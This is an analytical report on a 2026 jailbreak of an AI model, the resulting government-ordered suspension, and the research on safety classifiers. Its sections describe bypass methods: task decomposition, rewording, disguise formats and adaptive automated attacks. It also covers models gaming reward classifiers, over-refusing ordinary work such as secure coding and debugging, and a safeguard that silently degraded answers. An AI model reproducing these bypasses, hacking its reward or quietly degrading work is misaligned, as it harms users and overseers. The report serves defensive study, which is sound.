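Amazon researchers used requests presented as defensive work to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

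The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

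### Whether the safeguard had failed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, argues that the bypass was narrow. The company said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

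By 30 June Anthropic had tested this more thoroughly. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they couldn't already get.

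Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China gaining access to the model. Anthropic described the same finding as a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The two descriptions are similar because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who could switch off all of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5 without having been vetted.

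On this view, the vulnerabilities found in the demonstration matter less than what else someone could do with the technique. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, so it is weaker evidence about whether the technique would have worked on one that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic does state that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but a government that had to decide within days could reasonably have wanted more evidence. Still, uncertainty about what the technique could do is a much stronger reason to test it quickly than to order the model taken away from every user, including defenders.

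One could also deny that there was a jailbreak. Anthropic came close to this position when it said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If the classifier is meant to stop dangerous help, and the help wasn't dangerous, the classifier didn't fail.

The exploit demonstration makes that harder to accept. Anthropic lists exploit development in its high-risk category and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. So at least one of the answers looks more like something the classifiers were built to stop than like a harmless request caught in the margin. Eight other models could write the same code, which shows that the damage was small but not that the classifier worked as designed.

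Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using two different tests of failure. Under the first, a safeguard fails whenever someone gets an answer it was set to block. Fable's safeguard failed this test, and Anthropic accepts that, since it says the safeguards block this behaviour out of caution. Under the second, a safeguard fails only when someone gets dangerous help they couldn't get elsewhere, and the published evidence doesn't show that this happened. Anthropic had reason to prefer the second test, because nearly all small bypasses count as harmless under it. The first test is simpler for an outsider to apply, but a company can do better on it by blocking less, since that leaves fewer blocks to bypass.

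The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of harmful help. At launch, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial period. The statement of 12 June repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but omitted the institute's progress. That progress may be a worse sign for the classifiers than Amazon's finished but narrow jailbreak, since it suggests that a skilled team with more time might unlock many kinds of harmful help at once.

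Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This assessment is compatible with the British result, because a safeguard can be stronger than any other in use and still be broken with enough effort. Anthropic thinks that no current model can resist every jailbreak. It says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive and to catch them through monitoring, which is why it began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

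### The new classifier

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure features prominently in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), which reported the model's return.

Someone could still get past a 99% block rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even so, the repair was probably good enough for this technique. In practice, repeated attempts with the same technique will tend to fail for the same reason, and a hundred blocked requests might attract attention. Anthropic adds that the few answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

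The 99% figure is recall on requests that Anthropic already knew about and had used to design the classifier. An adaptive attacker who finds one approach blocked will try another, and the figure doesn't estimate how often other techniques will work. Fable 5 had done just as well on known techniques before the bypass. One of Anthropic's outside testers had found that it complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak methods. That result was available at launch, and the government had Amazon's report within days.

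The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no rate, so outsiders could not tell how many programmers were inconvenienced, although they could see how much of the known bypass the new classifier stopped. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so it had reduced the risk from one reported bypass partly by wrongly flagging more requests of a kind it meant to allow.

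### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on four scores. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. The other two scores measure how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

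If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak producing the same answer would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure the harm an answer does, and it would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the finding was informational, regardless of how the researchers obtained it.

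But a jailbreak is also evidence about the classifier, which its score may not reflect. Suppose a tester finds a technique, tries it on an old, well-known flaw and reports it straight away. The finding scores zero, although the technique might also work on flaws nobody has found. If assessors wait for proof of serious capability, they will learn about this kind of weakness late, but if they assume the worst, they will treat every small bypass as an emergency. The draft allows assessors to raise a score, which could cover this case, but its example reasons are severe outputs, jailbreaks with no near-term fix, and combinations with other known weaknesses. It would help to require testers to try each new technique on a few harder tasks before anyone scores it.

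Goodhart's law is also a concern here. If governments use the scale to decide when to intervene, developers will have a reason to argue for low scores, and capability gain is the easiest score to argue about because it depends on the choice of rival models and tools for comparison. Independent assessors would reduce the problem. Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks.

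### What legitimate users lost

Security professionals had complained about Fable 5's classifiers before the shutdown. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related," including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another researcher, said even asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so that block was a mistake by the company's own standard.

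These are individual reports and give no error rate. A practitioner quoted by the trade publication SecurityBrief says that, in their own tests, legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often than what they call Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" would suggest. Routine terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly listed vulnerability, often set them off.

Anthropic had reported that under 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, which is not a false positive rate. The figure includes correct flags, counts sessions instead of requests, and covers biology and distillation as well as cybersecurity. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the total. Anthropic's figure and the practitioner's experience can therefore both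 be accurate, but the practitioner's experience is more useful to a security team deciding whether to rely on the model.

AI researchers objected separately to a safeguard described in Fable 5's system card, which would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make the model less effective on them without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, the company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff," and switched to sending flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped these refusals altogether.

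The safeguard was outside cybersecurity, but it shows why visible blocks matter for measuring errors. Users can report a mistake if they get a notice, but if they quietly get a worse answer, they will probably blame the model or their own prompt, and the developer will hear of fewer false positives than there are. The 0.03% figure has the same weakness as the 5%, since most of the affected requests presumably came from a small group of people.

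Wrongly blocking a request usually does little harm when another capable model answers it immediately. Anthropic made that point at launch, describing a fallback to Opus as far better than a refusal. The harm is greater when the work needs the stronger model, or when no other model is ready to use, as in the Hugging Face breach that Bianco described for Cisco. The investigators there were doing incident response, which is also on Anthropic's benign list.

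### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, changed which requests were blocked. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safeguards let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Access to source code is a better clue to purpose than tone, since rewording a request won't give an attacker a company's private code. It is a poor clue for open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

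Most of the help the Amazon researchers had obtained was with finding vulnerabilities. The same general kind of help had led to a shutdown in June and a special classifier in July, but by September it was allowed. The change was consistent with Anthropic's existing argument that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws. But the July and September classifiers had different targets, so a drop in blocked requests between them partly reflects the change in rules.

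Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It attributes both reductions partly to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 requests, 40 of them searches for flaws in source code. If the company allows those searches, blocks fall by 40% even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Some of the reported reductions may also have come from removing the extra false positives that the July classifier introduced.

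Separate evidence suggests that the classifier improved. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 did. However, the language model had to infer purpose from the session, so it would have counted an attacker who sounded like a defender as a defender. The test can therefore show only that a classifier interrupts apparently honest work less often.

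*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the next release, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Neither the 55% nor the 60% is a false positive rate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and security teams can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

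Blocking fewer requests could have made the safeguards easier to defeat. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that could send up to 400 requests per task, see which ones were blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try again. Its goals included ransomware and data theft. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 had, which suggests that Anthropic removed many blocks without weakening protection against it. Because the attacker adapts, this is better evidence than a score on a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

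Human testers at Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, found a different weakness. They spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. But they reported 11 possible breaks, and in 10 of them they had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim but allowed the separate parts. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

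Anthropic counts the individual requests as permitted and expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. That may be right, but the company does not present it as a test result. The sessions used the same general weakness as Amazon's bypass, within about two months of the release of a classifier that blocked that bypass in over 99% of cases. That July figure could not be used to predict how Trajectory Labs would do, because it measured resistance to a technique Anthropic already had, and the testers were free to look for new ones.

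## Over-optimisation by users who search and developers who tune

Someone whose request a classifier blocks can reword it and try again. If each rewording independently has a probability p of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier blocks 95% of disguised requests, p is 0.05, and the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. If the developer raises the block rate to 99%, the attacker needs about 300 attempts for the same 95% chance. Making five times as many attempts is a lot of extra work for someone typing each request by hand, but very little for someone using a program to send them.

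### Dependence, rate limits and bans

Attempts by the same person usually aren't independent, because they all ask for the same thing and a classifier may block them all for the same reason. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran each test prompt 40 times on each of nine language models to estimate a separate pass rate for each prompt on each model. They discarded prompts if no model's pass rate fell between 20% and 80%, since repeating a prompt that nearly always or nearly never passes adds almost no information. A classifier's average pass rate can hide the same variation between prompts. All three rows below start from an average pass rate of 5%.

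| How the 5% average arises | Success within 20 attempts | Success within 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 5% chance | 64% | 95% |
| Half of attackers have a 9% chance per attempt, half have 1% | 52% | 72% |
| One attacker in ten has a 50% chance per attempt, the rest have none | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, most attackers never succeed, however many times they try, while a few get through almost at once. An operator who has measured only the average can't tell which row applies without testing repeated attempts at the same goal.

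Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because an adaptive attacker learns something from each refusal. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts. Without learning, reaching that chance would take about twice as many attempts.

Rate limits slow the search without changing the odds that any one attempt succeeds. At ten attempts a day, 60 attempts take six days. Bans cut the search short. If an operator closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with p = 0.05 has a 14% chance of getting through before the ban, and needs about seven accounts on average. The protection then depends on how hard it is to open another account, so identity checks help too.

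Bans like this also require a very low false positive rate. An honest user who sends 300 requests to a classifier with a 1% false positive rate has about a 58% chance of getting at least three false flags. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Both figures assume that all users are equally likely to be falsely flagged. Biologists and security workers are falsely flagged far more often than others, and a simple three-strikes rule would ban many of them.

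### Optimising against a learned reward

The best-known measurements of how heavy optimisation affects an imperfect score come from language model training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements were expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller models to imitate it and then optimised answers against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

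One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score R, measured from its starting value, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the original model would give. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each answer. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon losses overtake it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 candidate answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher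 gold scores and less over-optimisation.

Later work has qualified these results. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper limit on the divergence and not always its exact value. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing among n copies changes nothing, so the divergence is zero. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under common assumptions the true score changes direction at most once. Besides rising and then falling, it can rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments.

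The amount of data used to train a proxy limits how far it can usefully be optimised. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks reducing it. In experiments with M between 600 and 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log M. In the simplest form of the law, that 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

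### What carries over to a fixed threshold

A better filter, like a better reward model, leaves fewer errors to find. The peak in true reward has no equivalent here, because an attacker's search never benefits the operator and the attacker needs to pass only once. KL divergence is also a poor measure of a human attacker's effort, since a person can switch to completely different wording in one step.

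A fixed threshold combined with a learned reward can also lead a system to return unsafe answers without any attacker. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate N answers, discard those a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest quality score. Suppose each generated answer has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the safety model and outscores every possible safe one. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when N is 100, and at least 99% of the time when N is 500.

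Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" for the presence of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and "amplification" for the ranking's preference for those unsafe answers. They construct a case in which contamination and the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small, but a large enough N still makes an unsafe answer almost certain. To predict how safe such a system is, a developer therefore has to know both how accurate the filter is and how much searching happens behind it.

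### What a disguise costs the attacker

The formula for repeated attempts counts every success equally, but disguising a request can make the answer worse. In tests published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two formats of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science exam. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one format and 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so with the first format the model kept about 15% of its usual advantage over guessing, and with the second about half.

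The loss grows over a long task. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row, each as hard as an exam question, even the milder format cuts the chance of getting all ten from about 5% to less than 0.1%. This calculation overstates the protection against an attacker who can check each answer and ask again.

Cunningham and colleagues still worried about the difference between 32.3% and 49%. The loss of model ability varies so much between disguises that developers can't count on it as part of the defence. Attackers can look for disguises that preserve more of the model's ability, and the researchers thought they could probably develop new ones that do. An attacker needs only the best format they can find, so a large average loss offers little protection.

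Some disguises already cost almost nothing, like the softened wording in Karne's experiment.

### Tuning to a public benchmark

Developers also search for high scores. They usually compare guard models on a public benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled prompts, and can over-optimise for it without being dishonest. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a guard that all have a true recall of 80%, tests each on 100 harmful prompts and releases the one that scores best. If the versions make independent errors, the winner will score about 87% on average, although it protects users no better than the other 19.

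*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a judge model that developers tuned on 15 cases. After tuning, the model agreed with human labels on 80% of those cases but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies agreement of about 41% on the other 39. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard model that earned nearly perfect reward during training but got worse at recognising harmless test prompts. This happened when the harmless training examples resembled those from an earlier stage of its training.

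*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business, research or other professional work. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones.

But the two sets had different mixes of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts and only 10 of the new ones were harmless, so a guard that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last column below corrects for this by using Young's overall figures to estimate the drop in recall, assuming that each guard did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

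| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop in accuracy (points) | Estimated drop in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 |
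| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 26 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 47 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |

The correction removes most of the apparent drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Most of the drop remains for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell from about 91% to about 30%. A small drop can mean that a guard was poor to begin with, although Young suggests that models with small drops may be better choices in practice. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

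Young suspects that developers trained the guards on the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination). Any developer could have downloaded those prompts. The three guards with the highest public scores also had the three largest drops in recall, as one would expect if memorisation had inflated those scores.

The alternative explanation is ordinary distribution shift, in which the guards had learned something real about familiar kinds of harmful request and were then tested on a harder kind. Young designed the new prompts around framings likely to succeed. Some are also ambiguous, such as one asking which security measures protect against social engineering, a question a defender might well ask.

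Karne's results favour distribution shift, at least for Qwen3Guard, which caught nearly all of the blunt requests but missed most of the indirect ones. Nearly half of the blunt versions were new rewrites by a language model, so it wasn't just recognising memorised text. But the underlying requests were public, and Young accepts that the comparison can't prove or rule out contamination. A better test would use new requests in the same blunt style as the public ones. If recall fell on those as well, contamination would be the more likely cause.

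Whichever explanation is right, the public score greatly overstated how well Qwen3Guard would handle requests in professional language. Wang and colleagues propose replacing fixed test sets with ones that grow. When the existing prompts are too easy or too hard for a model, a search program writes new ones that the model passes about half the time. This makes memorising the test less useful, though developers could still tune a model to the kinds of prompt the program tends to write.

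### Training a model on a classifier's verdict

A developer can also use a classifier's verdict on each answer as the reward when training the target model. The model may then learn to satisfy the classifier instead of the policy the classifier is meant to enforce.

The simplest way for a model to satisfy a safety classifier is to refuse. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small model with a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard judged its output safe and 0 otherwise (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). WildGuard, a classifier not used in the training, then rated 100% of the model's answers safe, up from 64.7%. But the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers all of them, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

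When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of this model's answers safe, but a large Qwen model used as a second judge rated 86.5% safe. The two judges had differed by only 0.3 points on the model that refused nearly everything, so the choice of judge affects measured safety much more once a model starts answering.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this kind of training. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before any training, it gave 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful at least a 93% probability of being harmless. It never gave a harmless answer a probability that high of being harmful. A model rewarded for answers that Jev rates as harmless could therefore increase its reward by making its harmful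 answers more like those 30.

Lee and colleagues trained two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, and tracked the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. Two other judges, which never affected the reward, determined which answers counted as harmful. When the reward was the probability 1 − p, the main reference judge's labels showed such answers becoming rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The harmful answers that Jev detected usually fell faster, so those it confidently passed made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained.

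The result changed when they turned the same judge's output into a yes-or-no reward, with 1 for any p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The share of harmful answers that the judge confidently passed rose in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. HarmBench would not have shown this increase, because its attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

A yes-or-no reward is the same for an answer with p = 0.01 as for one with p = 0.49. It also makes training less steady. The training method compares eight answers to each prompt, and a prompt contributes nothing if all eight get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. When the yes-or-no rewards did differ, they differed by much more.

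These findings depend heavily on the reference judges. Two people checked 200 answers from runs with the probability reward. When Jev confidently passed an answer but the main reference judge objected, the final human label was "harmful" only 13.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstated the amount of missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. They didn't check the yes-or-no runs this way, so the rise there is a warning sign, not a measured increase in real harm.

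### Protecting the training loop

A more accurate judge is the obvious protection. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) covers 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. The models fooled the more accurate judges to a lesser extent, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

But accuracy on a fixed test set isn't enough to choose a judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on the fixed test, but judges that answered directly produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The ratings came from a larger model trained on readers' votes. The two kinds of judge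 had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the worse results.

Developers can also monitor training with a held-out classifier that never contributes to the reward, but this works only if its weaknesses differ from those of the reward classifier. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the reward, the rate of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed did not change according to one reference judge. According to the other, it rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content.

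Ensembles, which combine several judges into one reward, have the same limitation. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. Adding it would therefore remove half of these misses instead of nine-tenths. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation of reward models without eliminating it.

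Developers can also limit the optimisation itself, often by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence. In the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, because a model can then earn an enormous reward with no real improvement while staying close to its original behaviour. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

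Khalaf and colleagues instead tune the number of samples to stop at the peak, which requires some measurements of the true score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers, which removed the late drop in accuracy on a set of school maths problems. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy. This adds a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour, with a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 1.73 when r is 0.5. A developer with a weaker proxy therefore has to stay closer to the original model, and the method's guarantee fails if the true correlation is lower than the developer assumed.

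None of these limits can correct the classifier's mistakes. If 1% of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe, even a system that picks among them at random will return an unsafe answer 1% of the time. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on how far a restricted system can amplify such mistakes. In this example, one moderate restriction keeps the chance of an unsafe answer below about 11%, however many candidates the system samples.

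Lee and colleagues recommend that people audit any harm remaining after training. That is difficult too, because their two annotators agreed only weakly and never both marked the same confidently passed answer as harmful.

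## Training classifiers on reworded and adversarial requests

If a classifier misses softly worded requests, its developer can add such requests to the training data. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs made or chosen because they fool it. It is the most direct remedy for a classifier that relies on wording. Recent experiments show that it can work very well or make the classifier almost useless, depending largely on which harmless examples the developer includes.

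### The training loop

The loop has five steps.

1. Find inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. People can write them, a program can search for them, or a language model can reword requests from an existing dataset.
2. Label each input by what it asks for. A reworded harmful request keeps its label only if it still asks for the same thing, so someone has to check.
3. Retrain the classifier on the new inputs together with ordinary ones.
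4. Reset the threshold. Retraining shifts the scores of all requests, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false positive rate.
5. Test on kinds of attack that the training data left out, and start again with whatever gets through.

The usual way to write the goal is a min-max objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in R(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a request, y is its correct label and R(x) is the set of rewordings that ask for the same thing. f_θ(x′) is the score that a classifier with parameters θ gives to the rewording x′, and the loss L is large when the score disagrees with the label. E is the average over all requests. The developer looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss when each request is worded in the way the classifier handles worst.

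Suppose a classifier gives three wordings of one harmful request a 99%, 80% and 10% probability of being harmful. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the three losses are 0.01, 0.22 and 2.30. If the training data contain only the first wording, the loss is 0.01 and training barely changes the classifier. Averaging over the three wordings gives a loss of 0.85, while the min-max objective uses only the largest loss, 2.30. For a harmless request, the wording with the largest loss is the one that looks most suspicious to the classifier, so it can't do well by flagging everything.

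Developers cannot list every rewording of a sentence, so they take a sample and train the classifier on the wording it misjudges most. After training ends, an attacker can keep searching for other wordings that fool it.

### Turning a written policy into training data

To build the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers for every harmless and harmful category in their constitution.

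The researchers then varied this material while keeping its meaning, by having it translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes with several changes at once. For automated red-teaming, they gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to invent new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. At a fixed false positive rate, recall generally rose with the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of kinds of variation.

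Leaving out the harmless categories made the classifiers less robust to attack. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of permitted chemistry gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to limit false positives, which lets more attacks through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so this result is weak evidence about classifiers that a company could deploy.

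The red-teamers could also game a proxy, because an automatic grader scored each answer against a list of expected details. In many of the best reports, they scored well by getting very long answers or by asking a more innocent question whose answer overlapped with the list. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The next version had smaller classifiers, many more harmless categories and new thresholds. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points overall, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of the training variations. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without.

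### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing an answer often changes a guard model's verdict. They then developed a method that trains the guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, without needing new labels.

1. A language model paraphrases an answer and discards any version that it judges to have changed the meaning.
2. The guard gives each paraphrase a safety score pᵢ between 0 and 1, where a high score means safe.
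3. A rule chooses one target score p̂ for the whole set.
4. Training reduces the average distance from the target, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The rule in step 3 sets the target according to how skewed the scores are after conversion to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the rule sets a low target, for example the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, the target is around the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle, at about the 40th.

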